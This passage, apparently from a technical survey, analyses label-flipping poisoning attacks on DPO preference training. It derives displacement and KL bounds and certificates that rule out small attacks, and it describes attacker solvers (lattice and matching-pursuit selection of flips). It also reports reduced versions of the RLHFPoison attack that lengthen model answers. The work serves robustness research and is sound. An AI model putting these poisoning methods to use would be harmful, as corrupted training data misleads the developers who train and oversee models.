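DPO is one of several methods that penalise a small or negative margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes many of them as ℓ(z), where z is the same margin in each and the function ℓ differs. The logistic function gives DPO, a squared function gives IPO (identity preference optimization), and a hinge function gives the comparison part of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration).

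The proof by Yang and colleagues concerns the logistic loss. The extension to other losses is a separate derivation, not a theorem from their papers, but it needs only the chain rule. The clean gradient is ℓ′(z_i)βv_i. After a flip the loss is ℓ(−z_i), with gradient −ℓ′(−z_i)βv_i. The shift is therefore

−[ℓ′(z_i) + ℓ′(−z_i)] βv_i.

If v_i is not zero, z_i takes every real value as θ varies, so the shift is constant exactly when ℓ′(z) + ℓ′(−z) is constant. For the logistic loss, ℓ′(z) = −σ(−z), so the sum is −σ(−z) − σ(z) = −1 and the shift is βv_i, as before. For the squared loss (z − 1)², the sum is 2(z − 1) + 2(−z − 1) = −4, so the shift is 4βv_i. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) has slope −1 below z = 1 and slope 0 above it, so the shift is 2βv_i while the margin lies between −1 and 1, and βv_i outside that range.

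The table applies the formula to all six losses that Tang and colleagues list. It gives the factor that multiplies βv_i.

| Loss | ℓ(z) | Factor at z = 0 | Factor at z = 3 | Constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 2 | 1 | No |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 2 | 20.1 | No |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 4 | 8 | No |
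| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 0.5 | 0.09 | No |

Patrini and colleagues call a loss linear-odd if ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) is linear in z, which gives the condition above when differentiated. They list the logistic and squared losses as linear-odd and note that the standard hinge loss is not.

The effect of flips is easy to calculate because the shift is constant, but it can still be large. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on preference training with noisy labels, proves that IPO is not noise-tolerant, using a counterexample with a single prompt and a single pair of responses. This is because, under IPO's squared loss, flipping a fraction ε of the labels on one pair lowers the best margin from 1 to 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% of them lowers it to 0.4.

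A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. Random flips at a rate below one half then rescale the expected loss and add a constant, which does not change its minimiser. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies non-convex losses of this type. Only a linear loss can be both symmetric and linear-odd. For any other symmetric loss, the gradient shift is not constant, so the simple sum over flips derived above does not apply.

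### What β does to a flip

In DPO, the gradient shift from a flipped label is proportional to β, so reducing β from 1 to 0.1 makes each flip's shift one-tenth as long. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker may then need more flips to cancel a fixed target gradient. This conclusion depends on the target being fixed, because the gradients of clean pairs also contain β. At the start of training, a flip's shift is exactly twice as long as the clean gradient of the same pair, whatever β is.

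The scaling of the loss can even reverse how β affects the size of the shift. *Cal-DPO* (2024) writes the IPO loss as (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the log-ratio difference without the factor β. In this form a flip shifts the gradient by (2/β)v_i, so a smaller β makes the shift larger. In Tang and colleagues' form of IPO the shift is 4βv_i, so a smaller β appears to protect against flips. The two forms differ only in how they define β and in an overall factor.

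The effect of β on the trained parameters depends on both the length of the gradient shift and the curvature of the DPO loss, which contains a factor of β². Going from β = 1 to β = 0.1 divides the shift by 10 but this factor by 100, so the smaller shift acts on a much flatter loss surface.

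## From gradient shift to parameter displacement

Because flipping labels adds a fixed vector b to the gradient of the clean averaged loss F, the corrupted loss is

F̃(θ) = F(θ) + ⟨b, θ − θ_ref⟩,

up to a constant. Let B be an upper limit on the length of b, such as the sum of the K largest impact scores divided by N. Two bounds on displacement follow from B and the curvature m. One compares the minimisers of the two losses. The other compares two runs of gradient descent after the same number of steps, which is closer to practice because developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum.

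### How far the minimiser moves

Let θ̂ minimise F and θ̃ minimise F̃, and suppose F̃ has curvature of at least m everywhere on the line between them. Along that line, the slope of F̃ rises by at least m per unit of distance, so

⟨∇F̃(θ̂) − ∇F̃(θ̃), θ̂ − θ̃⟩ ≥ m‖θ̂ − θ̃‖².

The gradient of F̃ is zero at θ̃. At θ̂ it equals b, because the clean gradient is zero there. The left side is thus ⟨b, θ̂ − θ̃⟩, which is at most B‖θ̂ − θ̃‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by the distance gives

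‖θ̃ − θ̂‖ ≤ B/m.

The result is standard. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) proves it for any strongly convex function and also proves that the loss F̃(θ̂) exceeds the minimum of F̃ by at most B²/(2m). *Resampling methods for private statistical inference* (2024) states the version where a linear term is added to the function, and notes that the function need not be differentiable.

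The bound is exact in the worst case. If the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, the minimiser moves by exactly −H⁻¹b, as Spokoiny (2025) shows in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization*. For other losses this formula is only an approximation, which influence functions use. For a quadratic loss, when b points in the flattest direction, the minimiser moves a distance of ‖b‖/m. In a direction with 100 times the curvature, a b of the same size moves it only a hundredth as far.

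The margins depend on the parameters only through β(θ − θ_ref), so without a penalty term, dividing β by 10 puts every minimiser ten times further from θ_ref. The displacement caused by a given set of flips also becomes exactly ten times as large, even though each flip's gradient shift is a tenth as long.

An attacker can use the same inequality. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues show that if the corrupted gradient at a target parameter has length at most ε, the minimiser lies within ε/m of the target. When m is small, the minimiser can be far from the target even if the gradients match closely. In the targeted attack on the Reddit data, they matched the gradient shift needed at the target to within 9.4%. The target lay 40.3 from the clean solution and training ended 30.7 from it, so training ended at least 9.6 from the target.

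### How far two training runs drift apart

Now suppose both runs start at the same θ₀ and take full-batch gradient steps of size η:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇F(θ_t) and θ̃_{t+1} = θ̃_t − η∇F̃(θ̃_t).

Yang and colleagues bound the distance e_t = ‖θ̃_t − θ_t‖ by following it from one step to the next.

1. Let G(θ) = θ − η∇F̃(θ) be one step on the corrupted loss. The clean run's next position differs from G(θ_t) by ηb, since the two gradients at θ_t differ by b.
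2. The new gap is therefore θ̃_{t+1} − θ_{t+1} = [G(θ̃_t) − G(θ_t)] − ηb.
3. The map G brings points closer together. The difference G(θ̃_t) − G(θ_t) equals (I − ηH̄)(θ̃_t − θ_t), where H̄ is the Hessian averaged along the line between the two points. Its eigenvalues in the trained directions lie between m and the smoothness constant L. If η ≤ 1/L, the map multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηm.
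4. The triangle inequality then gives e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηm)e_t + ηB.
5. Since e₀ = 0, the first step gives e₁ ≤ ηB, the second gives e₂ ≤ ηB[1 + (1 − ηm)], and so on. Summing the geometric series gives

e_T ≤ (B/m)(1 − (1 − ηm)^T) ≤ B/m.

Each step adds at most ηB to the gap and removes at least a fraction ηm of it. The two effects balance at a gap of B/m, which is the bound for minimisers, so the bound during training never exceeds this value, however long training lasts. For log-linear DPO, L is at most β², so a step size of 1/β² or less is small enough for this result to hold.

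Early in training the bound is close to ηTB, because there has been little time for contraction. It levels off after roughly 1/(ηm) steps. With η = 0.25 and m = 0.0026, the highest curvature possible with 384 trained directions and β = 1, this takes about 1,500 steps. If m is 0.00001, leveling off takes about 400,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps the bound has reached only 22% of B/m. Stopping early therefore limits the displacement, even if the curvature is very low.

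The proof uses the curvature of only one of the two losses. It still works if the gradient difference varies with θ, provided the length of that difference never exceeds B in the region that training visits. The proof does not cover random batches, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the Reddit experiment, where Yang and colleagues trained on batches of 25,600 pairs.

### Why the bounds need a training ball

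Both bounds divide by m. The curvature of the logistic loss approaches zero as margins grow, so m is positive only inside a training ball. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that every training run, whether its labels are clean or corrupted, stays inside that ball.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because convexity and smoothness alone do not stop the runs from drifting apart. Yang and colleagues prove this with an example in which F is zero everywhere and the corrupted gradient is a nonzero constant b. The clean run never moves, while the corrupted run moves by −ηb at each step. After T steps the distance between them is ηT‖b‖, which grows linearly without limit.

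This flat function is not a DPO loss, because a log-linear DPO loss is constant only if every v_i is zero, and then flipping labels has no effect. DPO runs cannot keep separating at a constant rate. With η ≤ 1/L, a gradient step of length a lowers the loss by at least a²/(2η). The DPO loss starts at log 2 and never becomes negative, so the squared step lengths sum to at most 2η log 2. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the path after T steps is no longer than √(2ηT log 2). Two runs are therefore at most twice that far apart, a bound that grows with the square root of T. Yang and colleagues do not give this argument, but it supports their remark that a finite run stays in a bounded region.

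The guaranteed radius R is 186 for η = 0.25 and 100,000 full-batch steps, which is too large to be useful. At β = 1, a pair whose feature difference has length 0.63 could then reach a margin of 117, where σ(1 − σ) is about 10⁻⁵¹. The bounds are useful only if R is much smaller, and for unregularised DPO a small R is an assumption about how training behaves.

*ADPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, considers the region where every modelled preference probability lies between ε and 1 − ε. In this region, the loss has curvature of at least ε(1 − ε) as a function of the scores. Limiting the probabilities is equivalent to limiting the margins, since a preference probability approaches 0 or 1 exactly when its margin becomes large.

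### When the bound is empty

Let v_max be the length of the longest feature difference. If the reference policy is log-linear, the largest margin anywhere in the ball is u = βRv_max, and the smallest curvature factor is

c(R) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)),

which lies between e^(−u)/4 and e^(−u). The curvature m thus shrinks roughly exponentially in βR. Doubling the radius from u = 5 to u = 10 divides m by about 146.

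The ball itself also limits the displacement, since two points within R of θ_ref are at most 2R apart. A bound above 2R therefore adds nothing to the assumption that training stayed in the ball. If R is too small, the ball may not contain the runs, but as R grows, B/m soon exceeds 2R.

It is possible to work out how large an attack the bound can tolerate before it becomes empty. Take B to be the sum of the K largest impact scores divided by N. This is at least K/N times the average score. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at most the average of ‖v_i‖² divided by the number d of trained directions, and that average is at most v_max times the average length. Putting these together gives

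B/m ≥ d(K/N)/(βv_max c(R)),

so B/m can be below 2R only if K/N < 2u·c(R)/d. The right side depends on u and d alone.

| Largest margin u in the ball | c(R) | Limit on K/N with 1 trained direction | Limit on K/N with 384 trained directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 39% | 0.10% |
| 1.54 | 0.145 | 45% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 27% | 0.071% |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 6.6% | 0.017% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.091% | 0.00024% |

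The limit is highest at u ≈ 1.54. With 384 trained directions and 160,000 pairs, this bound for undefended DPO gives no guarantee beyond 186 flips, whatever the data and R. At u = 10, it gives no guarantee for even one flip. These are necessary conditions, so on a real dataset the guarantee may disappear with fewer flips. A more careful estimate of ‖b‖ could extend the guarantee to more flips, since the sum of scores assumes that all flips push in the same direction.

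In the Reddit experiment, the ball around θ_ref needs a radius of about 20 to contain the clean solution, because the attack target was the clean solution's mirror image on the other side of θ_ref and the two were 40.3 apart. In a ball of that radius, a pair with a feature difference of length 0.63 can have a margin of 12.7, which makes c(R) at most 0.000003. The curvature at the edge of the ball is too small to rule out an enormous parameter displacement, but this does not mean that the attack caused one.

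### Ten copies of one pair

A one-parameter example shows how close the bound comes when its assumptions hold. Ten annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, to one prompt. Let v = 1 when A is preferred, β = 1 and θ_ref = 0. Eight annotators choose A and two choose B. The averaged loss is

F(θ) = −0.8 log σ(θ) − 0.2 log σ(−θ),

with derivative σ(θ) − 0.8. The minimum is where σ(θ) = 0.8, at θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The two dissenting labels count as honest, so this is the clean solution.

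Flipping one label from A to B changes the derivative to σ(θ) − 0.7, a shift of 0.1 at every θ. A ball with R = 1.5 contains the clean solution. The smallest curvature of the loss in that ball is σ(1.5)(1 − σ(1.5)) ≈ 0.149, so the bound on the parameter displacement from one flip is 0.1/0.149 ≈ 0.67.

| Labels flipped from A to B | New minimiser | True displacement | Bound B/m |
|---|---|---|---|
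| 1 | 0.847 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.01 |
| 4 | −0.405 | 1.79 | 2.68 |
| 5 | −0.847 | 2.23 | 3.35 |

The bound overestimates the displacement by about 24% for one flip and 37% for two because it uses the curvature at the edge of the ball, 0.149. The average curvature between 0.847 and 1.386 is 0.186. At five flips, the true displacement is 2.23, but the bound exceeds the ball's diameter, 2R = 3, and so provides no information.

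Gradient descent behaves as the recursion predicts. With η = 1 and one flipped label, the runs are 0.1 apart after one step, which equals the bound. The distance is 0.175 after two steps, where the bound is 0.185, and 0.43 after ten steps, where the bound is 0.54.

An attacker could instead flip one of the two B labels. Nine labels then favour A, and the minimiser moves to ln 9 ≈ 2.197. This displacement of 0.81 exceeds the bound of 0.67 for one flip. The theorem still holds, because the new minimiser lies outside the ball and so violates the theorem's assumption. A ball with R = 2.2 covers this attack as well, but raises the bound to 1.11. The clean run and every corrupted run that the certificate is meant to cover must therefore stay in the ball.

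No ball is large enough for two flips of this kind, because they leave all ten labels in favour of A. The loss −log σ(θ) then keeps falling as θ grows, so its minimiser is at infinity. The minimiser is also at infinity if all ten clean labels agree, and one flip then brings it to 2.197, which is an unbounded displacement. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) excludes this case by assuming that no preference is certain. In a finite run, θ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With η = 0.25, it reaches about 10.1 after 100,000 steps if all ten labels agree.

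Spokoiny proves a bound that does not assume a ball in advance. It uses the curvature at the clean minimiser and how much that curvature changes nearby. For one flip in the original example, it guarantees a displacement of at most 0.82. For two flips its conditions fail, because they do not depend on the direction of the gradient shift, and a shift of the same size in the opposite direction would send the minimiser to infinity. A local theorem in *Resampling methods for private statistical inference* requires a smaller shift. With the same 80:20 split of labels, it applies only if fewer than 4.4% of them are flipped, so it does not cover one flip in ten.

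### Adding a quadratic penalty

A developer can create curvature instead of assuming it. The penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² used by Nika and colleagues raises it from m to m + λ. If both the clean and the corrupted run use this penalty, their minimisers differ by at most

B/(m + λ) ≤ B/λ.

The second bound does not require a training ball. With λ = 0.001, it is 2 when β = 0.1 and 1% of the labels are flipped, and 600 when β = 1 and 30% are flipped.

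The penalty also keeps the parameters within a known distance of θ_ref. At θ_ref the loss is log 2 and the penalty is zero, so the penalty at the minimiser cannot exceed log 2. The minimiser is therefore within √(2 log 2/λ) of θ_ref, or about 37 for λ = 0.001. Two such minimisers are at most about 74 apart, so only the bound of 2, not the bound of 600, is informative.

The penalty has a cost if the goal is to recover what unregularised DPO would have learned from clean data. The gradients of the two losses then differ by b + λ(θ − θ_ref), whose length in the ball is at most B + λR. Yang and colleagues derive the resulting bound for defended training. Without their defences, the same argument gives

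(B + λR)/(m + λ).

This is a weighted average of B/m and R, with weights m and λ. The penalty therefore improves the bound only if B/m is greater than R, and even then it cannot bring the bound below R. A developer who skipped DPO would also stay within R of the unregularised clean DPO solution, because θ_ref is the centre of the ball, so the penalty alone gives no better guarantee of closeness to that solution than not training.

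In the ten-pair example, setting λ = 0.1 lowers the clean minimiser from 1.386 to 0.897, and one flip from A to B lowers it further to 0.583. The flip now moves the minimiser by 0.31 instead of 0.54, but the result is 0.80 from the unregularised clean solution. When all ten labels agree, the penalty makes the minimiser finite, at 1.634, and one flip moves it by 0.39.

Results can be better than the bound suggests. Yang and colleagues trained on the Reddit data with λ = 0.001 and measured the KL divergence from the unregularised clean policy to each resulting policy. Each attack flipped 30% of the labels.

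| Labels | Unregularised DPO | DPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.069 |
| Flipped at random | 0.041 | 0.087 |
| Highest-scoring pairs flipped | 0.155 | 0.109 |
| Flips chosen to reach a target | 0.289 | 0.130 |

The penalty more than halved the effect of the targeted attack. But with clean labels, the penalty itself moved the policy further than random flips moved it under unregularised DPO. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on how damaging the corruption is, which a developer may not know.

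### From parameters to the policy

The inequality between KL divergence and parameter distance for log-linear policies turns a displacement bound into a bound on the policy:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ′) ≤ ½‖θ − θ′‖².

The proof by Yang and colleagues uses the logarithm of the normalising sum, A_x(θ) = log Σ_y exp(⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩). The log-probability of a response is ⟨θ, ψ(x, y)⟩ − A_x(θ), and the gradient of A_x is the average feature vector under π_θ. Substituting both into the definition of KL divergence gives

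KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ′) = A_x(θ′) − A_x(θ) − ⟨∇A_x(θ), θ′ − θ⟩.

The right side is the error of approximating A_x by a straight line from θ. By Taylor's theorem, this error is half the squared distance times the second derivative of A_x in the direction of θ′ − θ, evaluated at some point between θ and θ′. That second derivative is the variance of the features' component in that direction, which is at most 1 because feature vectors have length at most 1. This proves the bound for every prompt, and therefore for the average over prompts. Together with the displacement bound, it limits the KL divergence between the corrupted and clean policies to ½(B/m)².

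In the ten-pair example, suppose A and B are the only possible responses. The probability of A at the minimiser is the share of labels that favour it, which is 0.8 for clean labels, 0.7 after one flip and 0.6 after two. For one flip, the KL divergence from the corrupted policy to the clean one is 0.028, while half the squared displacement is 0.145. For two flips, the figures are 0.105 and 0.481. Much of the gap arises because the features of the two responses differ by only 1, so their variance is at most 1/4 rather than 1.

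The policy can also change little when the parameters move far. If all ten labels favour A, flipping one causes an infinite displacement, but the probability of A only falls from 1 to 0.9, the same drop as when the clean labels were split eight to two.

The Reddit results show a similar gap on a larger scale. For the targeted attack on undefended DPO, the displacement of 30.7 allows a KL divergence of up to 471, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.289. For the attack on the highest-scoring pairs, the displacement of 25.2 allows up to 318, and they measured 0.155. In the targeted case, the features of the candidate responses had a variance of about 0.0006 in the direction the parameters moved, while the theorem allows for a variance of up to 1.

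## How many corrupted pairs an attacker needs

The displacement bounds limit how far a given number of flips can move the parameters. An attacker instead has a target parameter θ† whose policy they want, and needs to know how many flips would make θ† the minimiser of the corrupted loss. The answer is also useful to a developer, because if no set of K flips achieves this, a person who controls K labels cannot make θ† the result of training to a minimum.

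### Choosing vectors that add up to a given sum

The log-linear DPO loss is convex, so θ† minimises the corrupted loss exactly when the corrupted gradient at θ† is zero. Flipping the pairs in a set A adds (β/N) Σ_{i∈A} v_i to the clean gradient, which gives the condition

β Σ_{i∈A} v_i = t, where t = −N∇F(θ†).

The clean data and the target fix everything in this equation except A. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues therefore treat poisoning as the problem of choosing, from a fixed list, the fewest vectors that add up to t. The factor N appears because they use the summed loss.

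If the loss has no penalty term, substituting the DPO gradient gives

t = β Σ_i (1 − σ(z_i(θ†))) v_i.

The equation would therefore always have a solution if labels could be flipped fractionally, by 1 − σ(z_i(θ†)) for pair i. Relabelling every pair at random, using the target policy's preference probabilities, would produce the right sum on average. But this could change a large share of the labels, and the attacker wants a small number of whole flips.

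Finding them is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is true even with one feature. Suppose every v_i is a positive number and the attacker wants training to end at θ_ref, so that DPO learns nothing. At θ_ref every factor 1 − σ(z_i) is one half, so the flipped v_i must add up to exactly half the total. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

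This hardness offers a developer little protection, because it concerns the worst case and an attacker can settle for an approximate solution. An attacker usually has to, since N pairs have only 2^N subsets and flipping labels can therefore reach only finitely many targets exactly. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the corrupted gradient at θ† has length at most a tolerance ε. The minimiser then lies within ε/m of the target, as described above.

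### A minimum number of flips

No vector βv_i is longer than 2β, so K flips produce a sum of length at most 2βK. Yang and colleagues conclude that a successful attack needs

K/N ≥ (‖∇F(θ†)‖ − ε)/(2β),

with the gradient and the tolerance both converted to the averaged loss. If the clean gradient at the target has length 0.1, β = 1 and ε = 0, the attacker must flip at least 5% of the labels, or 8,000 out of 160,000. If no feature difference is longer than 0.63, replacing 2β by 0.63β raises the minimum to about 25,400.

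To undo DPO altogether, an attacker must move the minimiser back to θ_ref. The clean gradient there is −(β/2)v̄, where v̄ is the average feature difference, so the attacker must flip at least a fraction ‖v̄‖/4 of the labels. The more the clean labels agree on a direction, the more flips this takes. In the example with ten annotators and v = 1, the clean gradient at zero is −0.3 and each flip shifts it by at most 0.1, so the attacker needs at least three flips, and three are enough to bring the minimiser to zero.

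### The coherence and spectral-norm certificates

The minimum above allows for flips that all push in the same direction. Yang and colleagues prove two stronger results that take the directions into account. Each gives a condition under which no set of K flips can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

One condition uses the coherence γ of the data, the largest absolute cosine between any two feature differences. Putting γ in place of the average cosine in the earlier formula for a sum of flips, and the largest impact score s_(1) in place of the common length, shows that the sum of any K flips has length at most

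s_(1) √(K + γK(K − 1)).

If t is longer than this limit by more than Nε, no K-flip attack succeeds. For vectors of length 1 with coherence 0.197 and K = 10, the limit is √27.73, or about 5.3, while the triangle inequality gives a limit of 10. Ten flips therefore cannot cancel a target gradient of length 6 in the summed loss.

The other condition uses the spectral norm ‖V‖, the largest factor by which the matrix V, with columns βv_i, can stretch a vector. Multiplying V by a vector of K ones and N − K zeros adds up the columns for K flips. That vector has length √K, so the sum has length at most √K ‖V‖. The table compares the limits for 200 unit vectors in 200 dimensions, with coherence 0.197 and a spectral norm of 2, which is typical for random vectors of this number and dimension.

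| Flips K | Triangle inequality | Coherence | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| 60 | 60 | 27.5 | 15.5 |

The coherence limit is better for small attacks, but it eventually grows in proportion to K, while the spectral limit grows with √K.

Coherence is also fragile because it depends only on the two most similar pairs in the dataset. If two annotators judge the same two responses, γ is 1 and the coherence limit is no better than the triangle inequality, which gives 10 times the largest score for ten flips. In the random subset of 401 Reddit pairs, where γ was 0.807, the coherence limit for ten flips is only slightly lower, at 9.1 times the largest score. In the subset chosen to avoid similar pairs, where γ was 0.263, the limit is 5.8 times the largest score.

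The spectral norm equals β√(Nλ_max(Σ)), where λ_max(Σ) is the largest eigenvalue of the average of v_i v_iᵀ over the whole dataset, so K flips shift the averaged gradient by at most β√(λ_max(Σ)K/N). If the feature differences all have length a and are spread evenly over 384 directions, flipping 30% of the labels shifts the averaged gradient by at most 0.028βa, whereas the triangle inequality gives a bound of 0.3βa. Real features are spread less evenly, which raises λ_max(Σ) and weakens the certificate.

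Either limit could also replace B in the displacement bound B/m, but the spectral limit does not extend that guarantee to larger attacks. With 384 trained directions and 160,000 pairs, the spectral bound guarantees nothing beyond 83 flips at best, compared with 186 for the triangle inequality.

The certificates can only rule out attacks. Even if t is short enough to pass both tests, an attack may be impossible because there may be no available set of vectors that points in the right direction.

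### How close the attacker can get

A certificate that rules out θ† does not by itself rule out a point very near it. Smoothness fills this gap. Suppose every attack with at most K flips leaves a corrupted gradient of length at least ρ at θ†. The gradient is zero at the corrupted minimiser θ̃, so for an L-smooth loss

‖θ̃ − θ†‖ ≥ ρ/L.

For log-linear DPO, L is at most β²λ_max(Σ)/4, plus λ if the loss includes the quadratic penalty. If the attack leaves a gradient of length exactly ρ at the target, the minimiser is at least ρ/L from the target and, by the ε/m result of Yang and colleagues, at most ρ/m from it.

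In the ten-annotator example, let the target be θ† = 0 and allow one flip. The clean gradient at the target has length 0.3 and a flip removes at most 0.1 of it, so ρ = 0.2. With L = 1/4, the minimiser is at least 0.8 from the target. The best single flip brings it to 0.847. With two flips, the guaranteed distance is 0.4 and the true distance is 0.405. The bound is close to the true distance because the curvature of the logistic loss is near its maximum around zero. It would be looser for targets with large margins.

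The guarantee is about parameters, and models with distant parameters can still have almost the same policy. Nika and colleagues show that, for any given target, a policy close enough to the target must also have parameters close to the target's, but the conversion involves a constant that they do not evaluate in their theorem.

### Tests on planted attacks

Yang and colleagues built two solvers for the selection problem. The lattice attack minimises the squared distance between the chosen sum and t, plus a penalty of M² for each flip, which favours solutions with few flips. The matching-pursuit attack works greedily within a fixed budget to bring the chosen sum close to t.

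Both solvers were tested on planted problems. Each problem was made by picking a random set of flips, computing its sum, and giving the solver that sum as the target t, so a solution always existed. These experiments measure whether a solver can find a hidden solution. They cannot show how many flips an attacker would need to reach a harmful target of their own choice.

If all vectors have the same length, matching pursuit is guaranteed to find all K planted flips when the coherence γ is below 1/(2K − 1). The synthetic collection of 200 vectors has γ = 0.197, so the guarantee covers at most three flips. Yang and colleagues ran 200 trials for each number of planted flips up to 60. Matching pursuit found every planted flip within the guaranteed range. Beyond it, the share found stayed high and fell gradually, so the guarantee is conservative.

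The same trials do not test the impossibility certificates. Ten nearly orthogonal unit vectors have a sum of length about 3.2, well below the limit of 5.3, so the planted targets never came near the range that the coherence certificate excludes. Low coherence limits how far K flips can push the gradient, but it also makes a feasible set of flips easier for the attacker to find.

The lattice search uses whole-number coefficients, so it could count the same flip twice. A large M prevents this, but if M is too large, the solver is biased toward too few flips. Yang and colleagues prove that no single value of M works for every dataset. In a synthetic test with 20 vectors and five planted flips, the theory called for an M of at least 1.69 to rule out double counting, but below about 0.68 to recover the smallest attack. No value met both conditions. Recovery was still almost perfect below 0.68,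 so the 1.69 requirement was stricter than necessary.

The experiments on Stanford Human Preferences used 768-dimensional embeddings and small subsets of the data. Both solvers found all seven flips planted among 50 pairs, the lattice attack in 0.69 seconds and matching pursuit in about 0.0001 seconds. In a harder test with ten flips planted among 401 pairs, matching pursuit did better on the low-coherence subset, often reaching a nearly exact sum after about ten choices. On the random subset, it chose more wrong pairs, and later choices sometimes moved the sum further from t. The recovery guarantee covered only two flips in the low-coherence subset and one in the random subset.

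They also retrained DPO to measure the effect of the flips. The policy trained with the seven flips was 0.224 from the clean-trained policy, on a scale from 0 to 2, so the flips had a real effect on training. In the experiments that compared the solvers' flips with the planted ones, the resulting policies were only about 0.012 apart. This small distance is weak evidence that the solvers chose the right pairs, because it changed little even at values of M where the lattice attack no longer found the planted flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small subsets, on which different sets of flips can train similar policies.

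Unplanted targets are harder to match. In Yang and colleagues' targeted attack on the full Reddit data, matching pursuit also chose the flips, and 48,000 of them still left the 9.4% mismatch mentioned earlier.

### Cheaper attacks from redundant labels

An attacker with a successful attack may be able to get the same result with fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues study this in their model of shifted label probabilities, with a reward model that is linear in n fixed features. Let v_i now be the features of the first response minus those of the second, regardless of which is preferred, and let p_i again be the probability that the label favours the first.

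The labels affect the expected loss only through the sum Σ p_i v_i, just as the labels affect the log-linear DPO loss only through v̄. Two sets of probabilities with the same sum therefore train the same reward model. If p₀ is the honest vector of probabilities and p_A is one that produces the attacker's target, the cheapest equivalent attack solves

minimise ‖p − p₀‖, subject to Σ p_i v_i = Σ p_{A,i} v_i and 0 ≤ p_i ≤ 1.

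This problem is convex, and it is a linear program if the objective is the total absolute change in the probabilities. Standard software can solve it, whereas choosing which whole labels to flip is NP-hard. One possible starting point is the fractional solution from the beginning of this section, p_{A,i} = σ(z_i(θ†)) for a pair whose first response is preferred.

The constraint consists of n equations for N unknown probabilities. When N is much larger than n, the attacker has a great deal of freedom. Kusaka and colleagues describe it with a projection P that keeps the part of a change in the labels that the features can register and removes the rest. Let δ = p_A − p₀ be the original change. For total absolute change, the minimum cost is at least

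‖Pδ‖² / max_i |(Pδ)_i|.

For the preference cycle described earlier, flipping all three labels gives Pδ = 0, and the cheapest equivalent attack is to flip nothing.

An attacker can flip fewer labels by choosing pairs with larger v. Suppose there is one feature, five pairs have v = 0.2, a sixth has v = 1, and every honest label favours the first response with certainty. Flipping the sixth pair changes the sum by as much as flipping the other five together, so the attacker needs one flip instead of five. The lower bound is also 1, so no attack can make this change with fewer flips.

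The upper bound is less useful for real labels. If the probabilities p₀ + Pδ all lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can use them, and the absolute changes sum to ‖Pδ‖₁. If some fall outside that range, the theorem mixes the projected change with the original one. If p_A contains even one label with probability 0 or 1, the mixture is the original attack, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a smaller attack exists.

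Kusaka and colleagues still found in synthetic data that an attack could use fewer flips. They flipped 10% of the labels at random and solved the convex problem for datasets of different sizes. The number of flips needed began to fall once N was about five times n. The lower bound and ‖Pδ‖₁ differed by a factor of about three to four, and the minimised number of flips lay between them. With one annotation per pair, they had to round the solution to whole flips, and for large N the resulting error in the trained preferences was about 10% of the attack's effect.

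They then applied the method to RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips labels to make a language model write longer answers. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels. They trained the full models with DPO, although the convex problem treats the features as fixed. The last two columns show how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flips | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, reduced attack |
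|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |

The method reduces the number of corrupted pairs an attacker needs by more when there are more training pairs per feature, which is consistent with the theory. On a third dataset, with about 3,000 training pairs and at least 3,072 features, it gave no reduction.

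The reduced attacks did not always have the same effect as the originals. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attack with 30% fewer flips had about half the original's effect. The comparison does not include an ordinary RLHFPoison attack with equally few flips, so it does not show how much of the remaining effect comes from the optimisation.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features to a fixed set never reduces the number of corrupted pairs needed to reach a given target, because the attacker has more equations to satisfy. This protection is weaker when the features are trained too. In the worst case, the n equations reduce to one, and the minimum number of corrupted pairs may fall sharply. However, the target is then only one of several reward models that could minimise the loss, and training may end at another.

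### Adding pairs instead of flipping labels

Nika and colleagues count the new pairs that the attacker adds and can design freely. Their loss is a sum over pairs plus a penalty (Λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², where Λ equals λ times the number of pairs. They hold Λ fixed as the dataset grows.

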